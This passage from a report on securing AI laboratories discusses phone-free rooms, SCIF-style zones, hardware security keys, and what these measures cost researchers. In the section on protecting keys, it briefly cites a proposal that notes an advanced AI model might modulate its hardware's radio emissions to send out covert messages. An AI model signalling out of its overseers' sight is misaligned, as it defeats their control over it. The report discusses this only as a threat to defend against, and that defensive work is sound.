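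The spaces where Sandia bars phones are a better model for an AI laboratory than its offices. The office rule relies on people noticing that a conversation is about to become classified and then putting their phones in storage. Researchers at an AI company would find that difficult, because a chat about a failed job can turn to an unpublished method within a sentence or two. Turning off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth is also a weak defence against an implant, which may be able to turn them back on or use the mobile network.

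### Proposals for AI laboratories

Thiergart and colleagues adapt the SCIF rules to AI companies. Their SL5 draft divides buildings into Red Zones, where protected information may be present, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from Red Zones. All equipment must use cables, and staff must remove or disable any radio hardware inside it.

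Any machine with network access to protected information has to be in a Red Zone, so nobody can reach that information from home. An ordinary phone-free room is less secure because it still allows remote login.

Each entrance has two interlocking doors, with sensors to detect anyone slipping in behind a colleague. Two authorised people must be inside at all times, and a weight custodian must escort anyone who isn't a custodian. If hundreds of researchers work in Red Zones, the laboratory will need a great many custodians, or its custodians will spend much of their time escorting people.

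Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a milder rule at level 4 of their scale for protecting research methods. Only company-managed devices could enter certain research areas. Staff would leave personal phones, laptops, wearables and USB drives in secure storage outside, and the company would enforce this with physical screening. The researchers would also ban Wi-Fi from buildings where people work on sensitive methods and restrict the most sensitive discussions to soundproof rooms. They call for full SCIF standards only at level 5.

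Taken literally, the level 4 rule would allow company-managed phones. An implant could record a meeting just as well on one of those as on a personal phone, so a laboratory worried about zero-click attacks should bar both.

### Which features protect the weights

A laboratory doesn't need every feature of a SCIF. Thiergart and colleagues say which features it needs depends on whether it wants to prevent only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage, dangerous behaviour by its own models and the theft of research methods.

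Sound insulation does almost nothing for the weights, because nobody can read two terabytes aloud. Photographing a screen is also very slow. Suppose a phone captures one screen of text every second, and each screen holds 5,000 characters of one byte each. Even for a 70-billion-parameter model at four bits per weight, this takes

35 × 10^9 / 5,000 = 7 million seconds,

or about 81 days. Software that displayed the data as dense patterns would be faster, but people in the room would be more likely to notice it.

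A cable is far more dangerous because some phones can store a terabyte and receive data at 10 gigabits per second. One of them could take a four-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model within minutes. Where machines hold the weights, the most useful safeguards therefore control who and what can get near those machines. Such safeguards include guarded doors, a second person in the room, a ban on portable devices, blocked ports and searches on the way out.

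Cryptographic keys are much shorter than weights. A 256-bit key is 64 characters in hexadecimal, so a single photo can capture it. If staff ever display or read out the keys that decrypt the weights, those keys need the same protection as a secret conversation. Keeping the keys in hardware that never displays them is safer.

Radio shielding also helps protect keys, because an attacker may be able to recover them from a machine's stray emissions. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might vary those emissions to send out its own messages. They want the machines that process protected models to be kept in shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

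For research methods, sound insulation and covered windows matter much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already ask companies at level 3 to block outside views into sensitive areas and to leave no notes on desks or whiteboards.

### Setting up a room

A laboratory that wants its first phone-free room could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the activities that need it. Good candidates are direct work on the weights, two-person approvals, enrolment of hardware keys, discussion of the few most valuable methods, and the security team's meetings about suspected compromises. If the list grows too long, people will start to ignore it.
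2. Draw the boundary. It should take in the ceiling space, vents and any glass walls. As a simple test, one person talks loudly inside while another listens at every wall, door and vent. For a formal test, SCIF inspectors place a loudspeaker six feet from the wall and four feet above the floor, and measure at several points.
3. Remove the microphones and cameras already in the room, including those in televisions, smart speakers and conference equipment. The workstations shouldn't have any either.
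4. Put lockers before the door, preferably round a corner from it. A phone in a locker right beside the door can hear people talking whenever the door opens, and may be close enough to connect to a watch or hearing aid inside. Lockers with chargers give people a reason to use them.
5. Install a wired phone and give everyone an emergency number that their families can call.
6. Screen everyone who enters. At first, a sign and a colleague who asks "phone, watch, earbuds?" may be enough. A room with access to the weights should have a guard and a metal detector.
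7. Monitor for radio signals, and decide beforehand who will respond to an alarm and how.
8. Write rules for visitors, cleaners, repairs and emergencies.

A wired desk phone can pick up sound in the room even when the handset is down. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center assumes that any model without government approval does this until a specialist has tested it. It also bars speakerphones on ordinary lines, with limited exceptions. A phone that can't meet its requirements must go where nobody discusses secrets. A laboratory can do the same by putting the phone in a lobby, where a receptionist answers calls from families and schools and fetches the person they need. A parent or an on-call engineer could also carry a receive-only pager.

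Fire alarms and public-address systems need similar care, since a loudspeaker can act as a microphone. SCIF rules require an amplifier on systems that only bring sound into the room. They allow two-way systems only if safety or security makes them necessary and people in the room get a warning when the system is on.

Visitors should leave their phones at reception, even if staff may carry theirs as far as the lockers. Cleaners should work while an employee is present, after staff have locked the screens and wiped the whiteboards. Repair workers need an escort who understands the equipment, because someone from the facilities team may not recognise an extra circuit board. Firefighters and paramedics must be able to enter immediately with their radios and phones. Afterwards, the security team can search the room and assume that the emergency crew saw or overheard anything left exposed.

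### Medical devices, watches and glasses

Some employees rely on electronic medical devices that they can't leave outside. ATARC's *The Future of Secure Work* (2024), a guide by a working group on secure workplaces, reports that American regulators list more than 6,000 types of these devices. US intelligence agencies adopted a policy in April 2024 that aims to give people who use them as much access to SCIFs as possible. The Navy may allow hearing aids, insulin pumps, glucose monitors and pacemakers in its SCIFs if a physician has ordered them and a security official approves.

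The guide openly argues for allowing medical devices, but its advice is practical. It recommends that testers examine each model independently and keep a list of those they approve. It also recommends disabling any camera, microphone or Wi-Fi connection that the device's user doesn't need.

A hearing aid needs its microphone, so the risk lies mainly in its radio, which in many models can connect to a phone by Bluetooth. The user can leave the phone in a distant locker and switch off the hearing aid's wireless functions, or the laboratory can pay for a model without them. The SL5 draft's ban on wireless devices, taken literally, would exclude many modern hearing aids, so a laboratory that adopts the ban should write an exception for them.

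A glucose monitor is harder to accommodate because its sensor often sends readings to a phone, which sounds an alarm when the user's blood sugar falls too low. If the phone is in a locker, the user may not hear the alarm. According to ATARC, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Sandia, doesn't restrict the medical device itself but bars the paired phone from Secure Space. A separate receiver with no microphone or mobile connection would solve the problem if the maker sells one and the security team approves it.

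The security team should finish reviewing an employee's wearable device before she needs the phone-free room. Sandia National Laboratories asks for at least 30 days. The reviewer needs to know what the device does, but the employee doesn't have to tell her colleagues why she wears it.

A simple rule for watches is to allow only those that can't connect to anything. Sandia National Laboratories' *Initial Security Briefing* counts some smartwatches as mobile devices, so staff cannot wear them in Secure Space. A guard at the door would struggle to tell which smartwatches are banned, so a laboratory would do better to bar them all. Fitness bands and wireless earbuds belong in the locker too.

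Smart glasses can have a camera and microphones and may look much like ordinary glasses. An employee whose only prescription glasses are smart ones can't work without them, so the laboratory should tell staff in advance to bring ordinary glasses. It could also keep a list of smart models, with photographs, at the door.

The SCIF specifications count devices with USB connectivity among the technologies that threaten a facility, so a guard who applied that category strictly would confiscate the hardware security key that a researcher needs to log in. The laboratory can avoid this by keeping a separate USB-only key for each person in a safe inside the room. Nobody then has to carry a key through the door, so guards don't have to tell real keys from storage drives in the same casing, and nobody will plug these keys into a less secure laptop elsewhere.

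A phone-free room doesn't protect a call unless the remote participants are in one too. If one participant joins from her kitchen with a phone on the table, an implant on the phone can record everyone on the call. The SCIF specifications allow video calls in rooms with better sound insulation and require staff to disconnect cameras used for unclassified calls after each use. The SL5 draft bans video conferencing in Red Zones. A laboratory with several offices could build a separate call room in each, with wired equipment and an encrypted link, and keep that equipment away from the machines that can access the weights.

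### How the rules fail

In December 2017 Omarosa Manigault Newman, a White House aide, secretly recorded the chief of staff, John Kelly, dismissing her in the Situation Room, where phones are banned. The public learned of the recording in August 2018, when she played part of it on television. On 23 October 2019, about two dozen Republican members of the House of Representatives pushed into a SCIF at the Capitol to protest a closed hearing. Some took their phones in, and the hearing started about five hours late.

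Manigault Newman broke the rule on purpose, which a sign and lockers can't prevent. The members of Congress were important enough that stopping them at the door would have been awkward. The equivalent in a laboratory is a founder who walks in with a phone because he is expecting a call. The rule has to apply to him too, especially since his phone is likely to be an attractive target.

Neither incident involved spyware, and both became famous because the people responsible wanted attention. They give no idea of how often somebody simply forgets a phone in a jacket pocket, which is probably the more common failure. An illustrative calculation suggests that this could happen fairly often. If people enter a room 60 times a day on 250 days a year, and forget their phones once in every 500 entries, they will bring in

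60 × 250 / 500 = 30 phones a year.

If an attacker compromised 10% of employees' phones, as in the campaign described earlier, about three of those 30 visits would involve a compromised phone. A detector that catches 90% of forgotten phones would reduce this to 0.3, or about one every three years if such campaigns ran continuously.

No single detector works for every device. A radio monitor can detect a phone when it transmits, and ATARC suggests comparing each signal with a list of approved medical devices so that a permitted hearing aid doesn't set off an alarm. But malware can keep a phone's radios silent while it records, and phones in the next office can cause false alarms unless the walls have shielding. A metal detector can find a silent phone, but it also finds belts and keys, so somebody has to check each alarm.

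Specialists can also search the room for hidden devices, a practice called technical surveillance countermeasures. Its purpose is to "detect and nullify" technologies that collect protected information, according to a US intelligence directive quoted in Secrecy News' *New DNI Directive on Technical Surveillance Countermeasures* (2008). Specialists may miss a device, and a visitor can leave a new one the morning after a search, so the laboratory also needs to control entry to the room between searches.

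A laboratory should let employees report honest mistakes without punishment. Somebody who finds a phone in her pocket halfway through a meeting will probably keep quiet if she expects to lose her job. She should be able to take the phone outside and report it, so that the others can stop talking and the security team can check what it might have picked up.

### A locker or a full SCIF?

If employees leave their phones in lockers outside a meeting room, an implant on an honest employee's phone can't hear the conversation. A SCIF also prevents this, but most of its extra protection is against other kinds of attack.

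| Threat | Meeting room with lockers | Full SCIF |
|---|---|---|
| Implant on an employee's phone | Stopped if everyone leaves their phones outside | Stopped if everyone leaves their phones outside |
| Phone that somebody forgets to remove | Depends on colleagues noticing | Inspections help; electronic detectors are optional under the 2020 rules |
| Person listening outside | Depends on the walls | Tested walls prevent casual overhearing |
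| Device hidden in the room | Little protection | Access control and specialist searches |
| Stray signals from equipment | No protection | Shielding, in facilities that meet the 2025 rules |
| Remote login with a stolen session | No protection | No protection from the room itself |

A laboratory can set up a phone-free room with lockers within days, for little more than the price of the lockers. A SCIF costs $350 to $1,000 per square foot, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. Stolley and colleagues say that accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months.

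For most laboratories, lockers are therefore the sensible first step, even if they also plan to build something stronger. They should start with the rooms where people discuss the most valuable methods. A laboratory that expects to need SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029, the target of Thiergart and colleagues, has to start planning construction now. Their draft allows the company's own chief security officer or site security manager to accredit the room. This may avoid a long wait for the government, but the company would be checking its own work, so it should pay outside specialists to test the room before anyone uses it.

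## What the measures cost researchers

Lockers are cheap, but a phone-free room takes up researchers' time whenever they go in or out. Other measures limit where researchers can work, intrude on their privacy or keep some of them out of jobs they could do.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose a laboratory has 400 employees, 150 of them researchers, and buys everyone two hardware security keys at an assumed $55 each. The keys cost

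400 × 2 × $55 = $44,000.

Prices vary by model, but even at twice the price the keys would cost less than one researcher's salary.

Now suppose that all 150 researchers work in a phone-free room. Each leaves it four times a day and loses three minutes each time at the lockers. Over 220 working days, they lose

150 × 4 × 3 minutes × 220 = 6,600 hours a year.

A researcher who works eight hours a day for 220 days works 1,760 hours, so the laboratory loses the equivalent of 3.75 researchers. At an assumed $150 an hour, the lost time costs $990,000 a year, more than 22 times the price of the keys.

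The table adds the other main measures. All its inputs are assumptions that a laboratory should replace with its own figures.

| Measure | Assumption | Money | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | Two for each of 400 people; enrolment takes half an hour for the employee and half an hour for security staff | $44,000 once | 400 hours once |
| Workstations used only for the weights | 20 computers at $2,500 | $50,000 every few years | Not estimated |
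| Two-person approval | 20 researchers make two requests a month; each request takes two people ten minutes | Little | 160 hours a year |
| Separate work phones | 50 people; a $600 phone every three years and $30 a month for service | $28,000 a year | Little |
| Phone-free room with lockers | 150 researchers, four exits a day, three minutes each | The price of the lockers | 6,600 hours a year |

The laboratory can reduce the largest figure by changing who uses the room and for what. If only the 30 people who work directly on the weights need it, the loss falls to 1,320 hours a year, or to 330 hours if they use it for just one session a day. If all 150 researchers instead use it only for a weekly discussion of the most valuable methods, the loss is also 330 hours over 44 weeks.

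A 2,000-square-foot SCIF costs $700,000 to $2 million to build, based on Area Development's range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. If all 150 researchers used it four times a day, the value of their lost time would exceed the construction cost within about two years.

The budget leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for approval. If each of the 480 yearly requests left a researcher idle for an hour, that would add 480 hours, three times as long as the approvals themselves take. A laboratory can avoid most of this waiting by keeping enough approvers on duty and letting researchers book access in advance.

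### What happened when companies introduced keys

*From TOTPs to Security Keys* (Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski, 2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence on employees' experience with hardware keys. It followed 34 employees of a medium-sized IT company in Germany in April and May 2024. For a week they logged in as usual, with a password and a time-based code, which most of them got from a phone. They then used hardware keys for four weeks, with a PIN for two weeks and a fingerprint for the other two.

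| | Password and code | Key with PIN | Key with fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average login time | 21.6 seconds | 19.6 seconds | 16.5 seconds |
| Employees' own estimate | 26.3 seconds | 14.6 seconds | 11.6 seconds |
| Satisfied or extremely satisfied | 21% | 59% | 70% |

The differences in login time were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. Employees nevertheless thought the keys were much faster and liked them better. Only the gain in satisfaction for fingerprint keys over passwords and codes was clearly significant.

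These results may be slightly too positive. The interviewer worked at the company, most participants were engineers, and people may have been reluctant to criticise something their employer was trying out.

Google saw a larger benefit when it gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees, about two each, as Lang, Czeskis and colleagues describe in *Security Keys*. During the period they studied, 3% of logins with one-time codes failed and none with keys did. Google's support staff estimated that the change saved them thousands of hours a year. CyberScoop reports that logging in with a key took nearly two-thirds less time than with a texted code.

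The researchers all worked for Google, which had helped to design the keys, but the roll-out was large enough that their figures should still be taken seriously. Most Google employees got a tiny key that they left in the laptop's USB port and only had to touch after typing their password. A laboratory that wants people to carry their keys and enter a PIN should expect a result closer to the German one.

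Either way, the login method makes little difference to the total. If 400 people log in twice a day, a five-second difference adds up to 244 hours a year. How often people log in matters more. If the 150 researchers had to log in eight times a day, at 20 seconds per login, they would spend 1,467 hours a year logging in. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) cites a study in which users accepted a second factor for some sensitive actions as readily as before, but became less willing when they needed one for every login. A laboratory could therefore reserve hourly logins for systems that lead to the weights.

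Lockouts are a bigger worry than speed. One German employee forgot their security key and could not reach the company's intranet. Others forgot their PINs after switching to fingerprints, so someone had to reset their keys and help them recover their accounts. Ten participants worried about carrying a key between home and the office. The study probably understates the problem, because it lasted only a few weeks and participants could fall back on the old login method.

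People who run such systems agree that account recovery is hard. *Challenges with Passwordless FIDO2 in an Enterprise Setting* (2023) reports that more than 60% of 118 surveyed professionals named it as a gap. Lassak, Pan and colleagues interviewed 28 security managers and experts for *Why Aren't We Using Passkeys?* (2024) and heard about the same obstacle, along with friction, technical problems and regulation. The laboratory's use of spare keys and in-person recovery makes the process safer but slower.

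Making old software work with security keys can be a bigger burden than buying the keys. Grammarly, which makes writing software, had to rework the whole connection between its login service and its cloud provider, then teach its engineers a new way to log in from the command line. It says the problem almost ended the project, and it advises checking first whether every critical system supports the keys.

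Researchers at AI laboratories often use SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote server by typing commands. *SSH-Passkeys* (2025) compared a new passkey-based login for SSH with traditional SSH key pairs. Eighteen of the 20 people who used passkeys finished the task in time without a critical error, compared with two of the 20 who used key pairs. Passkey users also worked about four times as fast. The study's team was testing its own design, but the gap is so wide that good tools can probably make stronger login easier for researchers.

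### Who bears the burden

On-call engineers can no longer fix problems from their phones. The phones can only alert them, so they have to keep their laptops and hardware keys within reach for the whole shift, even at dinner. A laboratory can add people to the rota so that each works fewer shifts, and pay them for the inconvenience.

For parents and carers, the main drawback of a phone-free room is that a school or a sick relative can't reach them directly. A receptionist can fetch them for urgent calls, but that doesn't help a researcher who wants to check every hour whether his mother has taken her medicine. If people like him quietly avoid projects that need the room, they may miss the laboratory's most important work. Shorter sessions in the room help them more than a better telephone does.

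People with medical devices may have to wait while the security team reviews a hearing aid or glucose monitor, and must tell somebody at work about a condition they would rather keep private. Starting the review when the laboratory makes a job offer would shorten the wait.

Hardware keys can exclude people too. In *Usability Assessment of the OnlyKey Hardware Two-Factor Authentication Key*, Zeidieh and Sharevski (2023) asked ten blind or low-vision people to set up one model of key. More than half could not, and participants found the key hard to orient by touch and easy to lose. But Lang and colleagues report that visually impaired employees at Google used keys successfully. The devices were different, and Google's staff may have had help with setup. A laboratory should let blind employees try several models and help them enrol.

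Remote staff are affected most if the laboratory allows work on the weights only from certain buildings, because they have to move, travel or change jobs. Hardware keys alone don't require this, since an employee can use one anywhere, but she may be days away from help if she loses both of her keys.

Some employees would have to carry two phones, though others might prefer that to having their employer's software on their own phone. *Lessons Learnt from a 2FA roll out within a higher education organisation* (2020) found that 36% of respondents to a university survey were unhappy about installing a work app on a personal phone. Only 2% used hardware tokens for the university's systems, and interviews suggested that few people knew about them. With a hardware key, employees need neither the app nor a second phone, unless they need a phone for other work.

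The strongest protections intrude much further into private life. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include relationship reporting, limits on international travel, reviews of publications and social media policies at level 4 of their scale for research methods. Level 5 adds on-site living quarters. They aim these rules mainly at spies and insiders, and a laboratory doesn't need them to keep a phone from reaching the weights.

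Level 5 also requires government-cleared staff or an equivalent vetting process for some methods. American security clearances normally require US citizenship, so a laboratory that insisted on them would lose access to many of the field's researchers. Even slower hiring is costly. If stricter rules led three of the 150 researchers to leave each year, and each replacement took half a working year to become fully productive, the loss would be

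3 × 880 = 2,640 hours,

twice what the 30-person room costs. The figure of three is invented, but a laboratory can find its own by asking people why they leave and why candidates turn down offers.

### Workarounds

When a rule makes work difficult, people look for ways around it, and some workarounds bring back the risk the rule removed. Lassak and colleagues refer to a limited "compliance budget", meaning each person will put up with only so much effort for security. Logins that feel slow use up more of it.

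In their study, the German company encouraged employees to generate codes in a phone app, but some put the secret used to generate the codes into their password manager, which then filled in both the password and the code. One participant pointed out that this left only one factor. Another said that people who can't remember a four-digit PIN write it down and stick it to their cards.

**Unofficial chat groups** can appear when the approved channel is awkward or doesn't work on people's phones. In March 2025 Jeffrey Goldberg, editor of *The Atlantic*, reported that the US national security adviser had mistakenly added him to a Signal group where senior officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen. The officials had secure government systems they could have used. Researchers at a laboratory, who face far less serious consequences, may do the same if they can't use work chat on a train. The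 laboratory then can't remove a compromised member from the group or find out what the attacker read. It is safer to allow a managed chat app for ordinary work and reserve the strict rules for a short list of subjects.

A second phone creates a similar temptation. Carrying two phones is inconvenient, and some employees will start forwarding messages to the one they prefer. In March 2015 Hillary Clinton said she had used a private email account as US secretary of state because she thought it would be easier to carry one device than two, though critics doubted this explanation.

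Sharing hardware keys defeats two-person approval. If an approver leaves his key and PIN with a colleague when he goes on holiday, she can approve her own requests, and the records will list two people. Such sharing can become common. In a 2017 survey of 299 medical staff, Hassidim and colleagues found that 73.6% had obtained a colleague's password. Hospital staff often need access urgently, which makes sharing more tempting than it would be in a laboratory. But a deadline can have the same effect, so the laboratory should always have more approvers on duty than it needs.

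Temporary exceptions often become permanent. The German company's login service did not cover every system, so employees kept using passwords and codes for the rest. Old software explained only a small part of this gap, and the company could have connected many of the systems. Twelve participants complained about repeated logins. Six preferred the keys but wanted to go back to passwords and codes for consistency.

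An attacker needs only one such exception, so each should have an owner and an end date. The server should withdraw it automatically on that date. If a team keeps asking for renewals, the laboratory should fix the team's tools or change the rule.

Optional measures tend to fail as well. *You still use the password after all* (Farke, Lorenz and colleagues, 2020) describes a small company where eight employees could choose between hardware keys and passwords for four weeks. Many gave up on the keys because a password manager was faster. Participants also worried about losing the keys and saw little benefit from them. Someone who has never had an account stolen may not see what a key prevents, so a laboratory that requires keys should explain why, ideally by demonstrating what an implant can do.

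### The dispute over security and speed

Those who want heavy restrictions early argue that a laboratory can't add protection against hostile states at the last minute, because secure buildings, vetted staff and new chips take years. Nevo writes that if American national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from such states, the country would still be years from being able to do it. Later protections also can't recover a model that a thief has already copied.

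Opponents reply that the restrictions slow research and drive away researchers. The only company to adopt them may fall behind its competitors, a problem Nevo acknowledges. Some experienced security engineers add that companies will never accept the full isolation needed to protect against states. They expect companies to adopt something weaker and call it equivalent, which could be worse than admitting that the weights are exposed.

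According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts on both sides of the debate over strong security generally did not deny that it was needed or that it imposed a heavy burden. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified that burden in particular organisations.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that levels 1 and 2 of their scale impose little burden. At level 3 the constraints become noticeable, though defence contractors and companies in other sensitive industries already work under similar ones. Levels 4 and 5 are likely to reshape how an organisation operates. At level 5, staff are not allowed to bypass the rules even if systems are down.

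This account concerns research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for methods than for weights, because methods exist in conversations, documents and people's heads. A company can keep weights in a few places and apply its strictest rules there.

The SL5 Task Force draft uses this difference by confining the tightest controls to the weight enclaves, because Thiergart and colleagues want to keep up the speed of innovation. They want a laboratory to prepare in advance so that it can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo also recommends creating this option in advance, and argues that doing so does not in itself slow AI progress.

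That position partly answers the objection, because a laboratory can design a building or test a new chip without changing how anyone works today. But preparation still takes money and engineers' time, and once the laboratory switches, even researchers outside the enclaves will have to work in secure rooms without the internet. It is unclear whether they can work as fast under those conditions. Anthropic's prototypes of isolated workflows are a sensible way to find out, because a laboratory that has never worked this way can't know what will stop working.

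Six months is also a long time if an attacker is already inside, so a laboratory that plans to activate SL5 later should still adopt the less burdensome measures now.

Nevo points out that a company bears only part of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model, so it has too little reason to invest in security. He estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars and wants the government to lead their construction. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) likewise call for public investment in protections that individual companies can't justify commercially. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. The economic argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but it supports public funding for defences against state attackers more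 than for hardware keys, which any frontier laboratory can afford.

### Protection gained for burden imposed

The table rates each measure by how much it helps against a compromised phone and how much it burdens staff. These ratings are judgements based on the attacks and burdens described above.

| Measure | What it adds against a compromised phone | Burden on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys, with every phone-based login switched off | Very high: the phone can no longer log in as its owner | Low after enrolment; higher for blind employees and people who travel |
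| No resets by the help desk for accounts that reach the weights | Very high: closes the easiest way around the keys | None on most days; severe for someone who loses both keys |
| No phone control of agents, approvals or systems that lead to the weights | Very high | Moderate, mainly for on-call engineers |
| Workstations used only for the weights | Moderate: mainly protects against a compromised laptop | Moderate for a few people |
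| Two-person approval at workstations | High if another control fails | Low if requests are rare, high if they are frequent |
| Egress limits | High if another control fails | Low, except for people who move large files |
| Phone-free room for a few subjects | None for login; high for conversations | Low to moderate |
| Phone-free room for all research | None for login; somewhat higher for conversations | High, especially for parents and carers |
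| Full isolation on the SL5 model | High, but partly duplicates the cheaper measures | Very high |

The measures in the first three rows provide most of the separation between phones and the weights, and they mostly change how people log in and approve requests. They still require money and engineers to repair old systems, so a laboratory should pay for those repairs before it builds an expensive room.

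Two-person approval and egress limits are good second steps because few people notice them on an ordinary day. A laboratory should watch how often people use each measure. If 20 researchers each made two requests a day instead of two a month, approvals would take about 2,900 hours a year.

The comparison covers only protection against compromised phones, so it understates the value of full isolation, which also defends against laptop exploits, stolen sessions and attacks on internet-facing servers. A laboratory that expects a state to try all of these may reasonably accept a burden that the risk from phones alone could not justify.
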